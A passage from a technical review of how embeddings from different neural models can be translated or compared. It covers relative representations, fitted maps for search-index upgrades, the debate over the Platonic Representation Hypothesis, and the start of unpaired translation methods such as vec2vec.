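and the lengths change too. Adding (1, 1) to all of A's vectors turns cat's relative representation from (0.8, 0.6) into roughly (0.97, 0.93). Moschella and colleagues rely on the fact that many networks contain normalisation steps that keep their vectors centred. Where a network lacks them, one can subtract the average first. Stretching a single axis also changes the cosines, and no such simple step undoes it.

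Relative representations with 300 random anchors raised the average cosine between a word's FastText and Word2Vec vectors from 0.01 to 0.86. A better sign of success is the average reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the correct word is the nearest neighbour, 1/2 when it is the second nearest, and so on. It was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. For two image models' relative representations of CIFAR-10 pictures, the average cosine was higher, at 0.97, but the average reciprocal rank was only about 0.3.

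### Joining encoders and classifiers without training

A classifier built for ordinary vectors cannot use relative ones, so researchers have to train a new classifier, or other decoder, on one encoder's relative representations. The decoder should then work with any encoder that has processed the same anchors. Moschella and colleagues call this zero-shot stitching because connecting the decoder to another encoder takes no further training.

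They tried it with four text encoders: two versions of BERT, Google's ELECTRA, and Facebook's RoBERTa. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. TREC sorts questions into six types, DBpedia sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, and the Amazon task predicts a review's star rating.

| Task | Raw vectors, own encoder | Raw vectors, other encoder | Relative, own encoder | Relative, other encoder |
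|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| DBpedia | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Amazon, five ratings | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Raw vectors from the wrong encoder are useless, while relative vectors keep most of the score on the first two tasks. The DBpedia average has a standard deviation of 21 points. The encoders come from different developers and don't all share a tokenizer, but this doesn't matter because each produces a single vector for the whole text.

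In a second experiment, across languages, Moschella and colleagues took separate RoBERTa models for English, Spanish, French and Japanese, and trained a classifier on English reviews to tell good ratings from bad. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The classifier scored 90.1 on English, 82.8 on Spanish, 78.5 on French and 65.7 on Japanese. A classifier using raw vectors did about as well as guessing on the other three languages. When sentences from Wikipedia replaced the reviews as anchors, the Spanish score was still 78.5, so anchors need not resemble the task's inputs.

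In image classification, switching a decoder to another network's relative representations lowered its score more when there were more classes. The decoder was trained on relative representations from a vision transformer (ViT) and then received those of RexNet, a convolutional network. On CIFAR-100 with its labels grouped into 20 broad classes, the score fell from 91.9 to 76.8. With all 100 classes, it fell from 87.1 to 57.8, and on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, from 78.9 to 30.8. The relative representations evidently preserve broad categories between networks much better than fine ones. Coarse labels had a similar effect in the stitching experiments with colours and noise.

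Moschella and colleagues suspect that there were too few anchors for RexNet, whose vectors have more entries (1,280) than there were anchors. This can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller ViT, whose vectors have only 384 entries, also scored just 48.3 on ImageNet when joined to the same decoder.

### How many anchors, and which ones

The number of anchors matters because a relative representation records only how x compares with each of them. Any part of x perpendicular to all the anchors is lost. If dog were the only anchor, the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) would both become 0.8. Preserving the full direction of a 768-entry vector takes 768 independent anchors, and adding more doesn't preserve its length. With a frozen image encoder, Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added anchors. When they trained the encoder together with its relative representation,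 extra anchors sometimes made training unstable.

Random anchors are a reasonable default. For the word embeddings, drawing anchors only from common words lowered the reciprocal rank in one direction from 0.94 to 0.84. Farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the input least like those already chosen, made almost no difference for words but raised the images' reciprocal rank from 0.27 to 0.37 in one direction.

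The same choice arises when the pairs are used to fit a map. *ERA* (Chivukula, Wang and Yoon, 2026) describes a Google system that translates search queries from one model's space into another's. Its score measures how well the translated queries reproduce the target model's own rankings, with 1 being perfect. With 400 paired documents from ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, farthest-point sampling raised the score from 0.36 to 0.57. On SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, it lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.25. Farthest-point sampling avoids the near-duplicates that random sampling wastes pairs on when a collection is full of them, but it wastes pairs on outliers when there are many.

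In wireless communication, each anchor also adds a number to the message. In *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024) try to use fewer anchors by grouping one model's vectors into clusters and drawing several inputs from each. Every model then averages its own vectors for a cluster's inputs to make one anchor.

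### Translating without a new decoder

Someone who wants to reuse a trained classifier may be unable or unwilling to train a new one on relative representations. Hüttebräucker and colleagues therefore convert the relative representation back to ordinary coordinates. The receiver starts with a random vector in its own space and adjusts it until the vector's similarities to the receiver's anchors match those the sender transmitted. This can recover the vector's length if the similarities are Euclidean distances and there are more anchors than dimensions, but not if they are cosines.

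Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, dropped the relative step and fitted maps directly, using about as many pairs as the vectors have entries. The receivers were linear classifiers that had already been trained on another encoder's raw vectors. Only the relative method needed new classifiers. The table gives average scores over all combinations, with 1 as the maximum:

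| Task | Own encoder | Raw vectors | Relative | Least squares | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The orthogonal map beat least squares on all four tasks, and on images it scored nearly as well as the classifier's own encoder. Least squares probably fits noise in the pairs, since there are so few of them. A linear map plus a constant, trained by gradient descent, did about as well as the orthogonal one. The comparison with relative representations is less clear, because they scored 0.76 on TREC in the original experiments but only 0.36 here, where the set of encoders was wider and the classifiers were simpler.

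Maiorca and colleagues also rescaled all vectors to length 1 before fitting. The orthogonal map's score on DBpedia fell from 0.66 to 0.60, and they concluded that text models store useful information in the length of a vector. On the other text tasks, though, the drop was no bigger than on image tasks.

They then translated from text to images, fitting maps on 2,000 news items that each had an article and a photograph. Some classifiers trained only on photographs sorted the news more accurately when they received translated article vectors than when they received photograph vectors. The task only requires identifying the topic, which an article usually shows more clearly than a photograph does.

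Rotations fit less well in autoencoders, which compress an image into a vector and rebuild the image from it. Between two training runs of the same autoencoder on handwritten digits, the orthogonal map reached a cosine of 0.90 and the more flexible map reached 0.94. The rebuilt images were equally accurate with either map.

One rarely knows in advance how two models differ. Rescaling the embeddings changes Euclidean distances but not cosines, and shifting them does the reverse. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, therefore compute several relative representations of each input, each with a different similarity measure, and combine them. They report that a well-chosen subset of the measures can do just as well, but they had no good method for choosing it.

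When anchors are very scarce, *Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) uses the shape of the two spaces to infer more correspondences, then fits the orthogonal map to the extended list. For joining image encoders to classifiers, this worked better than fitting the map to the original anchors alone, though the simpler method caught up once there were enough anchors.

### Replacing the model behind a search index

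Fitted maps are useful when a company changes the embedding model behind its search index. The index stores an embedding of every document, so the company normally has to encode every document again with the new model. With hundreds of millions of documents, that takes days of computing, and sometimes the original documents are no longer available. With a fitted map, the company can instead translate each new query's embedding into the old space or convert the stored vectors into the new one.

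*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) translates the queries. The main test used 20,000 documents to pair embeddings from an old model, MiniLM, with those from a new one, MPNet. Both are small text models. Vejendla reports that an orthogonal map recovered 95 to 97% of the new model's top ten results, and a small neural network recovered 98 to 99%. The neural network recovered only 72% when averaged GloVe word vectors, a much older technique, replaced MiniLM.

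The higher figures are hard to believe. Vejendla trained the maps to reproduce the old model's vectors, so a perfect map would return the old model's results. It could recover 99% of the new model's top ten only if the two models chose almost exactly the same ten documents out of a million. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, compared MiniLM with a different newer model, bge-base, and found that about 21% of bge-base's top ten were not among MiniLM's top fifty. Vejendla also reports recovering 59 to 72% with no translation, where Maystre and colleagues saw near-total failure. MiniLM's vectors have half as many entries as MPNet's, so it is unclear how untranslated queries could have been used to search the index.

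Zhao and colleagues object to the yardstick as well. A company that does nothing still has its old model, so a map is only worth using if it beats that model. They tested five kinds of map on 15 pairs of models, scoring each by how many documents judged relevant it placed in the top ten. Here are five of the pairs, with scores as a percentage of the new model's:

| Old model → new model | Old model | Best map |
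|---|---|---|
| MiniLM → bge-base | 95% | 64% |
| bge-small → bge-base | 98% | 78% |
| bge-base → Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97% | 86% |
| CodeSage small → base (code search) | 99.9% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B → 8B | 95% | 96% |

Only the map for the last pair, two sizes within one model family, beat the old model. It captured about a tenth of the benefit of upgrading, slightly less than the margin Zhao and colleagues had set in advance as meaningful. Belonging to the same family did not guarantee an improvement, as bge-small and bge-base show. Among the ten pairs of text models, CKA predicted fairly well which maps would do better, with a correlation of 0.75, but this relation did not hold once they included the code-search pairs.

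Maystre and colleagues had found large gains from stronger query models, probably because some of their document models were much weaker. In the upgrades that Zhao and colleagues tested, the old model already scored at least 92% of what the new one did, so even a good map could add little. Results on image search fit this explanation. In an upgrade from CLIP to a Qwen model in *RELAY* (2026), converting the stored CLIP vectors put the right image first for 61% of queries, compared with about 51% for the old system. RELAY's own method, which trains the new query encoder to work with the old vectors, reached 60%.

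If the company eventually wants to retire the old index, even a good map only postpones the work, because every document still needs a new embedding. Zhao and colleagues had more success without translation. They used the old index to retrieve 50 candidates for each query, then encoded and re-ranked those with the new model. For MiniLM and bge-base, this nearly matched the new model's quality after encoding 26% of the documents. Encoding 50 documents adds a delay of 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics card.

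Re-encoding is not always an option, for instance when a third party manages the index. Chivukula and colleagues searched an index built with Google's Gemini embedding model using queries from a small Qwen model from Alibaba. To translate the queries, they trained a small neural network on 4,000 documents encoded by both models. On five benchmarks, the translated queries achieved between 47 and 76% of Gemini's own score, measured by the quality of the top ten results. They fell short partly because queries and documents occupy different regions of an embedding space, so a map fitted on documents alone handles queries poorly. Further training on queries encoded by both models raised the range to between 71 and 92%. It helped even on ArguAna, although none of the training queries came from that benchmark.

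The training objective also mattered. Minimising squared error alone tends to squeeze the translated vectors into a narrow range of directions, which makes documents hard to tell apart. In a separate test of translation between two Google models, adding a penalty for this squeezing raised the ArguAna score from 0.34 to 0.46.

To close the remaining gap, ERA tries to predict which queries will translate badly and sends those to Gemini itself. Its operator therefore still needs access to the other developer's model to encode the training queries and to handle the ones ERA predicts will translate badly.

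## Do different models' representations converge?

Fitted maps and relative representations both depend on two models agreeing about which inputs are alike. If models agree more as they improve, translating between them should become easier, even when different developers built them. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", a 2024 paper from MIT, argues that models are converging in this way, even when one is trained on images and the other on text. Much of the dispute since then is about how to measure agreement, because the two most common measures give different answers.

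### CKA and mKNN

Both scores compare relations among inputs within each model, so neither requires a map between the two. Suppose that models A and B encode the same n inputs. To compute centered kernel alignment, or CKA, one subtracts each model's average vector and then tabulates all the dot products. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of A's vectors for inputs i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the same for B. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

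where each sum runs over all pairs. This is the cosine of the two tables, treated as two very long vectors. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling one model's vectors leaves CKA unchanged, while stretching a single axis changes it. Every pair of inputs counts, including unrelated ones, and the few directions along which the vectors vary most tend to dominate the total.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, uses only each input's closest neighbours. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A, then

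mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means the two models share three of an input's ten nearest neighbours on average. mKNN doesn't depend on the actual distances, the order of the k neighbours, or the arrangement of everything farther away.

In the three-word example, both scores are 1 for models A and B, because B is a rotation of A. In another model, C, the cosine is 0.6 for dog and cat, 0.5 for cat and car, and 0.4 for dog and car. Each word has the same nearest neighbour as in A, so mKNN with k = 1 is still 1 for A and C, but CKA falls to 0.87. No rotation can map A's vectors onto C's, because the angles between the word vectors in A differ from those in C.

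### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption would be two shadows of the same event.

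"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Second, larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one, while small networks settle on different approximations. Third, training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in large networks, which also narrows the options.

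They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. Events happen in sequence, and each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. If it learns this perfectly, the dot product of its vectors for observations a and b is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

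where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. Since images and sentences correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both. An image model and a text model would then have the same dot products apart from the constant, and after centring, a rotation would translate between them.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with each other. They then compared image models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, using mKNN with k = 10 and taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models, and the relation was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, agreed most with language models.

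However, the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument requires different kinds of data to correspond one to one, but a photograph can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech, and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains. More detailed captions did raise the agreement. They do not expect narrow systems built for a single purpose to converge, and they note that researchers' shared habits and hardware might make models similar for reasons unrelated to reality. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind of data. They preferred mKNN partly because exactly how similar two unrelated things are may not matter.

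*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that the idealised argument explains real models. First, co-occurrence probabilities may differ between training sets. Second, real models have to represent billions of inputs in a few thousand dimensions, and nobody has shown that vectors of that size can produce the required dot products. Third, the argument is about models trained to compare pairs of observations, while most language models are trained to predict the next token.

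Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object on philosophical grounds that agreement between models does not establish what the models represent, let alone that they are recovering a single reality. A translator can work even if that stronger claim is false, because it only requires the models to agree.

### How much agreement arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without their representations being more alike.

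CKA can be far from 0 even for unrelated models if their vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs. If both models produce random noise, with d numbers per vector and n inputs, the expected CKA is of order d/n. When d is large compared with n, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another within each model. Every pair of inputs then looks about equally unrelated in both tables of dot products, so the tables are similar. In the Wikipedia comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

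Chance inflates mKNN scores far less. If A and B are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in A has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in B, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01, however many dimensions the vectors have.

The other reason is that the reported score is the highest found across all pairs of layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, and the highest of 900 noisy scores will exceed a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, so their highest score rises even if their representations are unrelated.

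To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that about 95% of the scores do not exceed. If the score with the correct pairing is s, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score no better than the threshold becomes 0, and perfect agreement remains 1.

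They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of the distance that remains after the best orthogonal map, which matters directly for translation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are.

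Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, a weaker claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because identical distances imply identical neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

There is some evidence for shared neighbours beyond images and captions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how simulated scenes change, giving each network visual features from a different image model. Agreement on neighbours tended to rise during training when the features came from transformers. It stayed low for a network with features from a convolutional ResNet, so training on the same task was not enough to produce agreement.

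### Whether calibration removes a real trend

The correction has a weakness of its own. Suppose that a small language model has a highest CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, while a larger one has a highest CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11. This would be the right conclusion if chance affected all layers equally, but it does not. The expected CKA after shuffling is

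√(p_A p_B) / (n − 1)

where p_A and p_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions along which their vectors vary substantially. One pair of layers can therefore set the threshold while a different pair, with a much lower chance score, supplies the observed maximum.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested whether this matters in practice. Within each of four families of language models, they measured how consistently CKA with image models rises with the language model's size. The trend score is 1 if CKA always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

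| Language models | Trend in highest CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the highest chance score of any pair of layers. The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, but disappeared or reversed in the others. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

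Their evidence doesn't show global convergence, either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, and three models fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum should have avoided the problem, but on LLaMA-1 it also reversed the trend, to −0.88, contrary to their prediction. A routine choice in preparing the vectors mattered as much as calibration. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends in CKA and mKNN were 0.70 and 0.84 with Huh and colleagues' preparation, which limits extreme values before rescaling each vector to length 1. With the rescaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So the mKNN trend, which survived calibration, is not entirely robust.

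Shi and colleagues explain the conflicting conclusions by ordering the tests of agreement from stronger to weaker in a lattice. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on which of any two distances is larger, and therefore on every input's neighbours. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest test, but the main evidence for it comes from mKNN, one of the weakest. Two models can easily pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one, as A and C do in the three-word example.

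### Larger collections of images

In a set of only 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles. Two models will then give the same neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in an image model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

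Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and searching larger collections for their neighbours. With k = 10, mKNN between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. That is still far above chance (less than one in a million), but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between image and language models was stable when k was always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

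Shi and colleagues object that the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. The ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer to the query than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger collection is a harder test and the two scores are not comparable. Their measurements on up to 16,384 images support this, since mKNN gave nearly the same result with k = 10 and k = 100 when k was the same share of the collection.

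But Koepke and colleagues also say that larger collections test finer distinctions, and the objection does not show that models agree at that finer scale. The score also does not have to fall as the collection grows. The slopes that Shi and colleagues report imply that a tenfold larger collection would leave 27% of the overlap between image and language models, 62% between two image models, and 98% between two copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. The Pythia copies therefore agree on fine distinctions about as well as on coarse ones.

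Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend. Agreement with DINOv2 has levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rise, but the trend partly continued for two measures closer to plain text prediction.

The gap between images and text may arise because captions omit so much. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They measured agreement between two models by comparing how each ranks all the pairwise distances. Longer descriptions raised the agreement between image and language models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point the agreement was 51 to 58% of that between two image models. Within a single class of object the figure was 77 to 85%, so the models do not simply agree on categories and disagree within them.

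Language models agreed much more with each other. Six models from different families ranked the distances between descriptions within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This result is more relevant to exchanging vectors between language models than anything in the comparison with images.

### Neighbours versus distances

Gröger and colleagues contrast CKA with mKNN, but the two measures differ in two ways. CKA uses the numerical similarities between all inputs, while mKNN uses only the identities of each input's nearest neighbours. The trend in CKA might therefore weaken because models differ on distant inputs, or because they differ in the numerical similarities.

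*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two with a measure that spans the whole set but does not depend directly on distances. The measure counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. Across the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap rose with model size even after calibration, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. The paper concludes that agreement on which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

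The correlation may be so high because the two measures largely count the same thing. Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it and removing a longer one would make the tree shorter. In their measurements, about 88% of the links that two models shared were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links, which carry the information about larger structure, overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but with no established trend in model size. The trees therefore provide little evidence of global convergence.

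The other half of You and colleagues' experiment holds up better. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree on its length, after putting both models' distances on a common scale:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold above. With a tolerance of 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by about 10% gets a weight of 0.37, and with a tolerance of 0.01, a difference of about 1% has the same effect. The weighted scores, as a percentage of the unweighted ones, were:

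| Tolerance | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

The last row is less dramatic than it looks, because it requires agreement to within about 1%, which one would hardly expect from separately trained models. The middle row suggests that the two models' distances for shared neighbours often differ by about 10%. The improvement with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank, so larger models agree more on which inputs belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more on how far apart those inputs are.

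### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network's vector for an object is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object. A photograph of a dog on a beach might combine directions for "dog", "sand" and "outdoors". An object's attributes don't depend on the model, so every good model should pick up the same ones, though each model has its own direction and strength for each attribute and its own leftover noise.

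If different attributes have nearly perpendicular directions, the dot product of two objects' vectors is approximately a sum over the attributes they share, where each term is the product of that attribute's strengths in the two objects. Objects that share many attributes will therefore be close together in every model. The exact distances depend on the strengths, so they can differ between models even when the neighbours are the same.

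Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on embeddings from image models, text models and models that handle both. For most pairs of models, mKNN was higher between these features than between the original vectors, especially when one model handled images and the other text. Subtracting each model's average vector also raised agreement for every pair. Bangachev and colleagues discarded features active on more than a tenth of the inputs, so some of the gain from sparse features may come from removing what most inputs have in common.

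They also matched features across models and found correlations thousands of standard deviations above chance. This shows that the features are related, but it is weak evidence that they match closely, and in McCann's experiments they matched only loosely.

Text models agreed less on rarer words, with agreement falling roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error in a statistical estimate shrinks at the same rate as data increases, so much of the disagreement on rare words may be noise from limited training. No rotation or linear map can remove such noise, so translations of rare words should be worse. The models in these experiments had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models.

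The training objective may also matter. Shi and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which two networks learn by comparing pairs of inputs, but with different loss functions. With enough data, both networks rank all distances in the same order, though the distances themselves differ. When they trained small image networks with the two losses, however, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of networks, so the result does not carry over directly to real networks.

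### What each kind of agreement gives a translator

If the distances between embeddings are the same in two models, up to a common scale, then a shift, a rotation and a rescaling translate perfectly between them. If the distances nearly match, the translation is approximate, and its error is within the bound that Maystre and colleagues proved. An orthogonal map should therefore work well when CKA is very high.

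Agreement only on the order of distances would be less convenient, but the mismatch might still be correctable, for example if one model simply compressed large distances. Shi and colleagues looked for such a relation in 136 pairs of image and language models. They first fitted a straight line relating the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve. The curve typically explained only about another 0.1% of the discrepancy or less. The rest is scatter that no adjustment of the scale would remove.

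Shared neighbours alone guarantee only a rough translation. Given some inputs embedded by both models, one could find those nearest to a new vector in model A and place its translation among the same inputs in model B. At best, the translation would land in the right region, and the region can be no smaller than the scale at which the models agree. Image and language models agree stably when the neighbourhood covers 1% of the collection, or 150,000 items out of 15 million, and even then they share only a minority of the neighbours. This may be enough to identify a topic, but it is too coarse to pick out the correct item.

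A low score does not rule out translation. If B's vectors are A's with some axes stretched, then CKA is below 1 and the neighbours may differ, yet a linear map can undo the stretch exactly. Shi and colleagues show that this can happen between two training runs of the same network. In a linear autoencoder, gradient descent preserves differences in stretch that come from the initial weights. More data does not remove these differences, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does. Canonical correlations measure how well linear combinations of one model's numbers match linear combinations of the other's, so stretching an axis does not affect them. Shi and colleagues therefore expect them to be better than CKA at predicting whether a fitted linear map can link two language models, but nobody has yet tested this.

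Translating between two language models looks more promising than the dispute over images and text would suggest. The correlations between language models of different families are high, at 0.94 to 0.98, and were measured on fine distinctions among similar descriptions. But they compare only the order of distances, not their sizes, and use one vector for a whole description. They do not show that one model could use another's hidden state for a single token.

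All these scores also require paired data. Jha and colleagues' "strong" version of the Platonic hypothesis is that one can recover the correspondence from the vectors alone.

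## Translating without paired examples

Jha and colleagues' strong Platonic hypothesis is that one can learn to translate between networks without any paired examples, if the networks were trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. Two companies that wanted to make their models compatible would rarely need to translate this way, because they could collect paired data, but an attacker with a stolen database of embeddings would. Translation without pairs is also a demanding test of how similar separately trained models are.

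### When similarities identify the items

If someone removes the labels from model B's vectors in the three-word example, there are six ways to match the vectors to A's dog, cat and car. A matching's score is the sum, over all pairs of words, of the squared difference between their cosine in A and the cosine of the matched vectors in B. The correct matching scores 0. Exchanging dog and car scores 0.08, because the cosines 0.8 and 0.6 change places. The other four matchings score between 0.72 and 1.28, so the lowest score identifies the correct matching.

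If cat were equally similar to dog and to car, exchanging dog and car would also score 0, and no method could determine which matching was right. Xu and Kanan (2026) prove in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that if the items in a set can be relabelled without changing any of their similarities, every matching has a relabelled version that fits exactly as well. Their example is nine evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel. Turning the wheel by a ninth of a circle moves each hue to the next one's place without changing any distance. Running the matching program from 320 starting points instead of 5 made almost no difference. Adding more evenly spaced hues would not help either, but varying their brightness and saturation does.

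Exact symmetry is unlikely in natural data. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small change can remove a distribution's symmetries, but a sufficiently small change to a distribution without symmetries cannot create one. Near-symmetry is a more realistic problem. In the three-word example, the wrong matching scores only 0.08, so modest disagreement between the models could make it the better fit. This happened in the paper's experiments with autoencoders trained on photographs of celebrities. The method found the right translation in 28 of 35 attempts. In the other seven, it matched most faces to their mirror images, because flipping every photograph left to right hardly changes the collection as a whole.

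The difficulty also depends on whether the two models encoded the same inputs. If they did, and only the order is unknown, chance irregularities in the sample help because they make almost every distance between points unique. Syrota and colleagues show that the correct order can then be recovered in principle, even from a perfectly symmetric distribution. If the inputs differ, as with a stolen database, these irregularities don't help.

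Contrastive training, the usual method for text embedding models, makes translation without paired examples harder. It pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes all others apart, which tends to spread them evenly over a sphere. A perfectly even distribution would look the same after any rotation, so unpaired translation would be impossible. Since it works for several of these models, their embeddings must be far from evenly distributed.

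### From words to sentences

Translating embeddings without paired examples began as a way to build bilingual dictionaries. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) started with word embeddings trained separately on each language. They trained a linear map against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell translated vectors from genuine vectors of the target language. The map is trained to make the two hard to tell apart, which makes the two sets of vectors overlap. They then treated frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours after translation as known pairs, and refitted the map to them by Procrustes.

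Some words in a high-dimensional space lie close to a great many others and turn up as the nearest neighbour of words they do not translate. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this partly to chance. Conneau and colleagues correct for it by scoring a candidate translation y of a word x as

2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where W is the map and r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A word that is close to everything has a large r(y), so it has to be unusually close to x to win.

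Dar (2025) explains in *mini-vec2vec* why these methods do not carry over directly to whole sentences. Languages have limited vocabularies, and most words in one have a counterpart in another. Some of the methods also use word frequencies. But two random samples of sentences have no such counterparts, and hardly any sentence occurs often enough to have a useful frequency.

### The parts of vec2vec

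Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, was the first to translate sentence embeddings without pairs. For each model it has an input adapter, which converts that model's embeddings into a common space, and an output adapter, which converts vectors from the common space back into the model's own. Between them is a network T that all the embeddings pass through. (Jha and colleagues call T the shared backbone, but it has nothing to do with the pretrained backbones of the embedding models.) With the adapters written as In and Out, the translations in the two directions are

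F(x) = Out_B(T(In_A(x)))

G(y) = Out_A(T(In_B(y)))

All these parts are small multilayer networks, and they train together on four losses:

- The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as in word translation. Some compare translated vectors with the target model's genuine ones, and others compare the two models' vectors in the common space.
- The reconstruction loss, ‖Out_A(T(In_A(x))) − x‖², requires an embedding to survive the trip into the common space and back to its own model.
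- The cycle loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖², requires it to survive translation into the other model's space and back.
- The distance-preserving loss penalises differences between the dot product of two embeddings and the dot product of their translations.

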